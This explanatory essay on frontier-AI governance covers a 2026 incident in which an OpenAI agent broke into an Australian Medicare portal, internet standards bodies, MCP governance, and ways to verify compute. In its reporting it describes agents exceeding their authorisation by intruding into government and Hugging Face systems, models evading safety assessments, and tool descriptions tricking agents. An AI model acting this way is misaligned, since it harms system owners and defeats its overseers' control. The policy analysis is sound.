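The damage seems to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems for individual claims and payments, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal.

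OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August but did not notify Australia for another four weeks. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, its email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Albanese's office did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

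On 23 September, Albanese told reporters in New York about the breach. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and in November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Most of these dates come from those documents.

### What the United States owed Australia at each date

On 18 June, the United States probably had no obligation to Australia under norm (c). OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion, so American officials probably did not know about it either.

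Australia could argue for a broader duty to regulate dangerous testing in advance, but on the public record it would be hard to show that the US government should have foreseen this breach. The government knew that frontier models could break into computers, since fear of hacking had apparently led it to restrict Anthropic's models six days earlier. But that fear was about malicious users, and OpenAI's agent was doing research. Anthropic and Google had also not yet disclosed their own models' breaches.

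**In August**, the answer depends on whether OpenAI told the US government. If it did not, the government still lacked the knowledge the norm requires. Once OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face attack, the broad reading might have required officials to ask whether its agents had also broken into foreign systems. The question would have been reasonable, but neither *Corfu Channel* nor *Trail Smelter* clearly establishes a duty to ask it.

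If OpenAI did tell American officials, Australia would have a stronger case that those officials should have passed on the warning. The portal stayed online for almost five weeks after 12 August, and someone else could have exploited the same flaw. *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to warn, but Albania had failed to warn of a danger in its own waters, whereas this flaw was in Australia's software. Norm (j), on reporting vulnerabilities, is closer to the facts, but the text reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021) sets no deadline.

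OpenAI informed Australia by email on 10 September, but that alone did not mean the US government knew. American officials must have known by the time of Albanese's announcement two weeks later. By then the intrusion was long over and the portal was offline, so even under Australia's own standard, which expects a state to end harm when it can, the United States had little left to do.

At most, it may have owed Australia help with the investigation, such as making sure OpenAI kept its records. Under older cases about attacks on foreigners, a state was also expected to pursue and punish those responsible. Applying that expectation to a company whose software caused harm would go well beyond those cases.

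Australia's claim is weak at all three dates, partly because so little damage occurred. Under *Trail Smelter*, the harm must be serious. Governments also disagree about whether entering another state's computers without damaging them breaches international law, even when a spy agency does it. If an agent had shut down Australian hospitals after American officials received a warning, Australia would have a much better case under the same rules.

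### Why Australia turned to domestic law

Lawyers commenting on the 2026 incidents have focused on the companies' liability under national law. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face as part of their job, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* explains that American law does not extend this rule to AI agents, because they are neither employees nor legal persons. A victim would instead have to prove that the company or its staff were negligent.

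A criminal case would be even harder. The main federal hacking law covers people who access a computer "intentionally", and Calo thinks prosecutors would need to show at least recklessness. This also limits what Australia could expect from an American investigation, because even a willing US government might have no crime to prosecute.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has accepted recommendations that would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*. His government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The offence would be close to due diligence, but the duty would fall on the company instead of its home state. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

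An Australian reporting duty may be difficult to enforce against a developer whose staff and computers are abroad. The United States could enforce a similar duty much more easily, but once its government received a report of harm to another country, it could no longer say that it did not know.

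## Why internet engineers could set standards by consent

Australia may struggle to enforce a reporting duty against an AI developer based abroad. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) cannot enforce its standards, yet companies worldwide follow them. Some writers hope that a similar body could set standards that AI developers would follow. Whether that would work depends on why companies follow the IETF's standards.

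### How the IETF makes a standard

The IETF's habits go back to ARPANET, a network funded by the US Department of Defense that began operating in 1969. Bucknall and colleagues recount that an informal group of graduate students designed its first protocol, the rules its computers used to exchange data. The students called their notes "Requests for Comments" to signal that nothing in them was official. The IETF, which dates from 1986, still publishes its standards in that series.

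The Internet Engineering Task Force's open working groups still decide by rough consensus, which chairs often gauge by asking people in the room to hum. The groups also expect engineers to build and test a design, not only describe it.

In 1992 the engineer David Clark told an IETF meeting that its participants rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Running code lets engineers settle many arguments by experiment. If two companies build the same design and their machines cannot exchange data, everyone can see that something is wrong.

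AI developers have no equally clear test of safety, because a model that behaves well in every trial may still behave badly in use. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants better testing partly because powerful models may evade assessments.

Governments have no seats at the IETF. A committee of ten regular participants, chosen at random, appoints most IETF leaders. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, a similar committee forms and can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

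In practice the IETF is less open than these rules suggest. Companies pay staff to take part full-time, and a handful of them employ the people who proposed many of its key protocols. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. They also cite critics who say a confrontational style of debate keeps non-profit organisations out.

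This weakens the IETF's claim to speak for everyone who uses the internet. It probably weakens compliance less, because the companies that write many of the drafts also build much of the equipment and software that has to follow them.

### How TCP/IP beat the official standard

The internet runs on a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gets each packet of data to the right address, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure the packets arrive complete and in order. In the 1980s their main competitor was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the body that is now the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU.

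OSI had far more official support. The European Community, national telephone administrations, and the computer makers IBM and DEC all endorsed it. Its committees of national delegations tried to finish the whole specification before anyone built it. They had so many competing interests to reconcile that the result was enormously complex, and manufacturers found it hard to make products that worked together.

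Universities were already using TCP/IP. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing the OSI standards were arranging their work by email that ran on TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought TCP/IP so many users that OSI had no realistic chance of displacing it, and official requirements to use OSI faded in the United States and Europe.

A network that cannot connect with others is of little use. Every university or company that joined the TCP/IP network made it more useful to the next one, and governments could not easily offset that advantage by endorsing a different standard.

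The IETF's procedure only partly explains why people adopted internet standards. Engineers published TCP/IP in 1981, five years before the IETF existed. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET disabled its older protocol, so computers on that network had to use TCP/IP. Some early users therefore did not choose the standard freely, though most later ones did.

It is also hard to tell how much of TCP/IP's success came from its head start and how much from its design. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vinton Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson credit its simplicity. They call for an "IETF for AI", mainly to help models, agents and tools from different makers work together, which is a much narrower job than deciding how fast companies should develop AI.

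### Two payoff tables

Choosing a network protocol is a **coordination problem**, in which everyone gains by making the same choice and nobody gains by switching alone. Suppose two companies must each choose standard A or standard B. In each cell below, the first number is Company 1's payoff and the second is Company 2's.

| | Company 2 uses A | Company 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 uses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
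| **Company 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability Company 1 assigns to Company 2 using A. Company 1's expected payoff is 2*p* from A and 2(1 − *p*) from B, so it should choose A whenever *p* is above one half. If the IETF publishes A and each company expects the other to follow the IETF, both choose A. Neither then has a reason to switch, and nobody has to check on them.

In a **restraint problem**, everyone would gain if all held back, but each party may gain by not holding back. For example, two AI laboratories can each either hold back a dangerous line of development or race ahead with it.

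| | Laboratory 2 holds back | Laboratory 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Laboratory 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Laboratory 2 holds back, Laboratory 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Laboratory 2 races, Laboratory 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Laboratory 1 gets 1 more by racing in both cases. Both laboratories therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

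A published standard of restraint does not remove the incentive to race, even if everyone admires it, but a penalty can. If a government fined any laboratory that raced, and the fine lowered its payoff by more than 1, each laboratory would do better by holding back, whatever the other laboratory did. The IETF has never needed such a penalty to get companies to adopt its basic protocols.

### Would laboratories hold back if others did?

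Some people in the industry say that laboratories race only because they expect others to, and would slow down if they could be sure of their rivals. Amodei came close to this view on 12 September 2026. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. He proposed three steps:

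- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

With the payoffs in the table, assurance would not be enough, because a laboratory certain that its rival would hold back could still get 4 by racing, against 3 for holding back. The argument works only if racing alone yields less than 3.

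Suppose racing while the rival holds back is worth 2, because the laboratory that races also risks losing control of its own model. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is then better whenever *q* is above one half. Evaluators who can confirm what a rival is doing could raise *q* above that level.

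So the disagreement is largely about how much a laboratory gains by racing alone. Amodei gives reasons to think it may gain little. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in it.

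Most of the damage from a frontier AI accident would fall on people outside the company responsible, while the company would keep the profits from being first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few largely unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' money.

**The pledges since September are a limited test.** Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

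OpenAI's pledge shows that one laboratory will match another's commitment to be inspected. But a laboratory can admit evaluators without slowing development, so the pledge gives little evidence about whether one would match another's slowdown.

The inspection has also turned out narrower than Altman suggested. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds a similar shortfall across the laboratories and attributes it partly to the intellectual property they want to protect. Rivals can rely less on an evaluator's findings when the evaluator's access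 is limited.

Anthropic went further in late November, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research on the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

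A laboratory facing the payoffs in the restraint table would not delay on its own, since it would get 0 if its rival raced. Anthropic's delay therefore suggests that a short delay hurts a laboratory less than the table assumes, or that the company was willing to accept the loss. Some of the work also served Anthropic's own interests, because better security makes its model harder to steal. OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies were responding to risks in their own operations rather than holding back in exchange for a rival's restraint.

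Google does not seem to have slowed its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a blog that republishes news and commentary, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may still have delayed work that outsiders could not see.

Repeated dealings could help laboratories keep an agreement, because they face the same choice with each new model. A laboratory that breaks the agreement gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 that time, but if its rival then races on every later model, it gets 1 instead of 3 each time. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the laboratory values the payoff from each model at least a third as much as the payoff from the one before.

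The threat of retaliation can deter a breach only if the rival would notice the breach and have a later round in which to respond. Amodei believes that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If a laboratory thinks one lead could grow until nobody can catch up, the threat of later retaliation will not deter it.

Amodei says the best method is regulation, which "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes. But he expects laws to take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, with evaluators making the companies' promises easier to check, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

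American competition law could make that difficult. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output. If the court found that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and set their own timetables, but then they would not be promising each other any restraint. Amodei has asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

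Critics suspect that he wants the rules for Anthropic's benefit. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that a company's self-imposed limit becomes a competitive advantage if the state imposes it on rivals that had not adopted it. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

Even if Amodei is sincere, the critics may be right about the effects. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is worth more to the leader than to a company trying to catch up, so laboratories that are behind have less reason to agree to it. The table doesn't show this difference because it gives both laboratories equal payoffs.

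### Agent protocols, where the comparison fits best

The same companies have had little trouble agreeing on how agents should connect to other software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI agents use outside tools such as calendars and databases. Without a common format, developers might have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. OpenAI, a competitor, began supporting MCP in March 2025, and Google later backed it.

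By February 2026, about 15 months after the release, a researcher had identified more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that provide tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. The comparison is rough, since anyone can write an MCP server on an ordinary computer, while early internet users needed expensive machines and access to a closed research network. It still shows how quickly a standard can spread when people benefit from using the same one as others.

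Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used the same protocol while competing fiercely, which is good evidence for the distinction between coordination and restraint. Rivalry alone cannot explain why they have not agreed on a slower pace. They all gained from sharing a protocol, but each might lose business by slowing down.

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others under the Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues compare how the IETF and MCP choose their leaders:

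| | IETF | MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may contribute** | Anyone | Anyone may contribute to MCP |
| **Who chooses the leaders** | Mostly a committee of randomly drawn participants | Eight companies appoint all but one member of the foundation's board; MCP's own leadership is by invitation |
| **How long leaders serve** | Mostly two-year terms | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
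| **How participants can remove a leader** | Petition, then a three-quarters vote | No procedure |

The eight companies are Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They hold the highest class of membership, which the foundation's charter caps at eight. Members in the next class share one seat on the board, and other members have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto a change to the charter. Within MCP, only the two lead maintainers may propose changes to the project's governance.

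Other projects under the Linux Foundation spread power more widely. PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, also has a lead maintainer, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. The foundation for cloud computing software does not cap the number of members in its highest class.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or reject a security measure that their employers disliked, though they do not claim that the leaders have abused their position. Unhappy users could in principle copy the code and start a rival protocol, but the companies whose support the rival would need already back MCP. People follow a standard because others use it, and this network effect also makes it hard for them to leave.

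### The cost of adding security late

A coordination problem can leave everyone with a poor standard. Suppose two companies use an insecure protocol that is worth 2 to each, and a secure one would be worth 3 to each if both adopted it. If only one switches, both get 0. Each company should switch only if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to switch too.

The internet's early designers trusted one another and gave security little priority. Even after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in 1988 and led to the first emergency response team, safer protocols spread slowly. The IETF standardised encryption for web traffic by 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Websites needed a certificate, which cost money and was notoriously difficult to install.

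Websites adopted encryption more widely after their incentives changed. Let's Encrypt gave out free certificates, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites. Other secure protocols still lack similar incentives. Engineers introduced DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names from forgery, in 2005, but its adoption remains below 10%. So even at the IETF, consent has often not been enough to get secure protocols widely used.

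MCP has begun to show the same pattern. A study of MCP servers with access controls found that 96.6% of those it tested had a flaw related to how programs registered with them. In November 2025 the maintainers switched to a different registration method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP software could pass a command from a settings file to a computer's operating system without checking it. An attacker who could alter the file could run programs on the machine. One proposed remedy would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting in the usual way. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, which leaves protection to whoever builds the application.

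Bucknall and colleagues say they have not shown that MCP already has a serious security deficit. They also point out that many weaknesses lie in the models. A malicious tool description may trick an agent into causing harm even if the protocol works perfectly. MCP's concentrated leadership might also be an advantage, since two people who want a disruptive repair can order it faster than a large group can agree on one.

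### Whether a shared aim would be enough

Komaitis argues instead that the internet succeeded because democracies and autocracies accepted that networks should be able to connect, even though they disagreed about privacy and censorship. He sees no such shared aim for AI, because governments cannot agree whether it is mainly a source of economic growth, a scientific tool, a weapon or a commercial product.

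He is right about AI in general, and the lack of agreement makes it hard even to write a common standard. Agent protocols are an exception because the shared aim is again interoperability.

But the history of OSI suggests that a shared aim matters less than he thinks. Its supporters also wanted different networks to connect, and that did not persuade people to adopt their standards. The desire to reach everyone already using TCP/IP mattered more. A shared aim may not be enough to secure restraint either. Amodei, Altman and Musk all say they support pacing frontier AI development, but each could still lose by being the only one to slow down.

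### Other candidates for technical steward

Several existing bodies could maintain shared standards for frontier AI:

| Body | Who takes part | What it is best placed to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through their joint AI committee | National standards bodies | Set requirements for how organisations manage AI |
| NIST, the US standards agency | US officials, with advice from industry and researchers | Publish guidance and technical standards |
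| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | Share safety methods among developers |
| International network of AI institutes | Government testing bodies | Agree on how to test models |

**ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)** have the broadest international membership of the four. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify that a company meets it. Customers may insist on the certificate, which gives the standard some force. But a laboratory can run its management system well and still not know when a model is too dangerous to develop further. Their work also depends on national delegations, as OSI's did.

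NIST has been quicker to work with the companies that write agent protocols. It cannot compel developers to follow its guidance, but the US government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts, much as it required encryption on federal websites. Foreign governments may not regard NIST as neutral. Its programme for agent standards aims to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", as quoted by Bucknall and colleagues.

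Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the **Frontier Model Forum** in 2023. Its members know how their own models work, and they can compare testing methods and warn each other about weaknesses. If they tried to agree on limits to development, they would face both the incentives in the restraint table and the antitrust problem. They also could not bind a company that stayed outside, and no Chinese developer was among the founders.

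The international network of AI institutes, which governments launched in 2024, is the most promising place to standardise testing. Its members have run joint tests to compare their methods, and some belong to governments with legal power over developers. China was not a founding member, so tests agreed in the network would not automatically apply to Chinese models.

Testing and measurement are partly a coordination problem, because one laboratory's figure is more useful if others calculate it the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how far AI speeds up the company's own research, estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI hopes publishing such figures will encourage shared measurement norms across the industry.

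A laboratory whose figures would alarm the public has a reason to choose a different measure or publish nothing. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track and report how much AI is speeding up their work, rather than leaving this to consent.

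## Whether AI has a single point of control

A law on frontier AI would be easier to enforce if every developer needed something that a government or an international body could withhold. A control point is a resource so concentrated that whoever controls it can set conditions for everyone who needs it. The master list of domain names, which ICANN coordinates, is a control point for the internet, and advanced chips may be one for AI.

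### Why domain names need a single root

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. The root is a master list of the servers for each ending, such as .org, and those servers point to example.org. An internet provider usually runs a program called a resolver, which follows this chain for its customers.

Two rival DNS roots could give different answers for the same name. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) warned that customers of different providers could click on the same link and arrive at different websites. A resolver could not detect the conflict, because it accepts the first answer it gets.

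The Board, a committee of senior engineers linked to the IETF, also considered whether two authorities could share part of the system, for example by having one assign names with an odd number of characters and the other assign names with an even number. Both would first have to accept that rule, so there would still be one agreed set of rules.

ICANN has an authority that the IETF lacks, because a company that wants to sell domain names under a new ending needs an entry in the root and has to accept ICANN's contract to get one.

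ICANN's authority still depends on the people who run networks. Private networks can use their own names, and each resolver's operator chooses which root servers to consult. Operators rarely choose a rival root, because their customers might then reach the wrong site or none at all.

### What ICANN refused to do for Ukraine

Until 2016, Verisign, the American company that maintains the root file, needed approval for every change from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. According to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016), the agency's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October, and on 20 October it released Verisign from the need for approval. ICANN and Verisign had already run a parallel system for 90 days to check that they could manage without the government. The United States kept a seat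 on the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to use the root against Russia. Fedorov (2022), writing as Ukraine's deputy prime minister just after the full-scale invasion, requested "strict sanctions" in the regulation of domain names. He wanted ICANN to do three things:

- revoke the Russian endings .ru, .рф and .su;
- arrange for the cancellation of the certificates that secure websites under those endings;
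- shut down root servers in Russia.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes him as saying that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority" and maintains neutrality. When a request concerns a country's domain, ICANN mostly checks that it comes from authorised people in that country. Marby thought acting on another country's request would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC, the regional registry that Ukraine had asked to withdraw Russian internet addresses, took a similar position.

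Marby also told Ukraine that no one actor could control the internet or shut it down, according to Engadget's *ICANN says it won't kick Russia off the internet*. That is true of the internet as a whole, but ICANN and Verisign have the technical means to change the root file, though they could not make every operator accept the change. Russian operators could have kept an old copy of the root, and other governments might have prepared an alternative in case they were targeted next. ICANN would then have lost some of the consent on which its authority depends.

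### Advanced chips compared with the root

AI models do not need unique names to work, so two laboratories can train models without knowing about each other. A registry of models might help regulators, but a developer who stayed out of it would lose much less than a website that stayed out of the DNS. An ICANN for AI would therefore need a source of authority other than control over names.

The most promising candidate is computing power. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four features that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms:

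- **Detectability**: large clusters of chips need conspicuous buildings, power and cooling.
- **Excludability**: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiability**: inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Concentrated supply**: a few companies carry out essential steps in making them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, show how few companies the production of advanced AI chips depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They assess only technical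 feasibility, not whether the governments and companies involved would agree.

| | Root of the DNS | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Why is it concentrated?** | Each public name must have one meaning | The chips are very hard to make |
| **Can people bypass it?** | Yes, but they lose reliable contact with everyone else | Yes, by smuggling chips, building rival factories or finding ways to use fewer chips |
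| **Who controls it?** | ICANN, with Verisign under contract | A few companies and the governments with power over them |
| **Is that party neutral?** | ICANN claims to be, and refused to punish Russia | No. The United States uses export controls against rivals |

The reason control is concentrated strongly affects how hard it is to maintain. People have little reason to want a rival DNS root because it is less useful than the common one, but a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one, so governments have to police chips. Their control could also weaken if another country learned to make comparable chips.

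American export controls show the lack of neutrality. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and much of the equipment for making them. Sastry and colleagues report that China retaliated with controls on raw materials for chips. They also describe concern that the American controls were speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips, especially after Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made processor in its phones. Others pointed out that China had wanted independence in chips long before 2022, so the controls may have affected its plans less than critics thought.

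The United States gave up its role in the internet's root zone expecting the internet to keep working as before. But if it put chips under a neutral body, it would give up a way to hold back a rival. Large data centres have the same problem as a control point. Sastry and colleagues found that three American companies dominated the rental of computing power outside China. These companies could check their customers and refuse dangerous work, but foreign governments would have little reason to regard them as neutral.

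### Why inspectors cannot count cyber weapons

People familiar with the UN cyber talks may doubt that anyone could verify an AI agreement, since they have heard for years that cyber arms control is impossible to verify. For cyber weapons, the doubt is well founded. Inspectors can count warheads but have no comparable way to measure a state's strength in cyberspace, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* explains. *Cyber Disarmament* (Benincasa, 2026) attributes this to the makeup of cyber capability, which combines software, expertise and working practices that mostly also have civilian uses. Cyber weapons also need no large physical plant, as *Trust but verify*, an essay on cyber peace, points out.

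Showing an exploit to an inspector can destroy its value, because the inspector learns which flaw it uses and the software's maker can fix the flaw if it finds out. Allies face a similar problem. The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* notes that a country can sell fighter jets without making its own fleet much less effective, whereas an exploit becomes less useful to everyone once an ally uses it.

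Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* quotes the researcher Pleil, who found that experts saw no chance of verification because inspections would have to be so intrusive. She recommends banning certain actions instead of certain tools. Most UN cyber norms already deal with conduct.

Large training runs differ from cyber weapons in two ways. They need thousands of chips, often for months, and a developer can tell an inspector how many chips it has without making them less useful. Doubts about whether cyber weapons can be counted are therefore weak grounds for the same doubts about large training runs.

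The cyber precedent is better evidence about finished models, because weights are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that running one copy of a large model might take only a few dozen chips. An agreement on how people may use copied models would be about as hard to verify as an agreement on exploits.

Inspecting a training run also has drawbacks. An article in War on the Rocks recommends asking what else an inspection would disclose and whether it would detect a violation soon enough to be useful. Inspectors at an AI company could learn enough about a model, its data or its code for a rival to copy them.

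### Six ways to check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, looks for ways to check compliance without exposing such secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers used their declared computing power as they said, and that nobody was using undeclared computing power. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which they think could eventually give meaningful evidence of compliance. Anyone cheating would then have to get past all six.

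| Layer | How it would work | What is still missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips record traces of their own activity | Secure designs that rival states trust, and manufacturers willing to adopt them |
| **Network taps** | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable taps and reliable ways to analyse the data |
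| **Sensors outside the chips** | Power meters help estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat part of it | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked records |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations in confidence | Whether anyone who knows about a violation will report it |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff | Whether staff can lie without detection |
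| **National intelligence** | States use their own spies and intercepts | How well it works, and whether other states can check the findings |

States could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would record the time and a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data that, in practice, changes whenever the data does. If inspectors later had questions, the operator would have to show that the work it had declared matched the recorded traffic. The method does not address computers that inspectors don't know about.

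Rival states would also have to trust the monitoring devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design a device together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

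An international body could test a random sample of the finished devices. If it examined one in every 1,000, and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one tampered device would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The body would also have to recognise the tampering.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reason that governments can rule out secret, dangerous development if they account for nearly all AI chips and can confirm that those chips are doing something else. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

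- **10,000 H100s** use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of that size. Satellite images can usually reveal such a site.
- **1,000 H100s** can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.
- **100 H100s** fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test also relied on the assumption that nobody was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

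Sales records would narrow the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If inspectors then tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would at least stop growing.

### What happens to a threshold when training gets cheaper

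Many proposals apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

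Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency improves threefold every year. After three years, it would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit in three of the four proposals.

Violations also become easier to hide as training needs less compute. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for a large training run. A site with 1,000 of them would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after three years the same site could match the capability of today's 10²⁶-operation run in about three and a half months.

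**The threefold rate is very uncertain.** Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a rate, although they say that the pace of such changes determines how long current enforcement methods will remain useful. The rate may differ between capabilities, and past improvements do not guarantee future ones. Quite modest changes in the assumption make a large difference:

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
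|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | About a year |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 3½ months |
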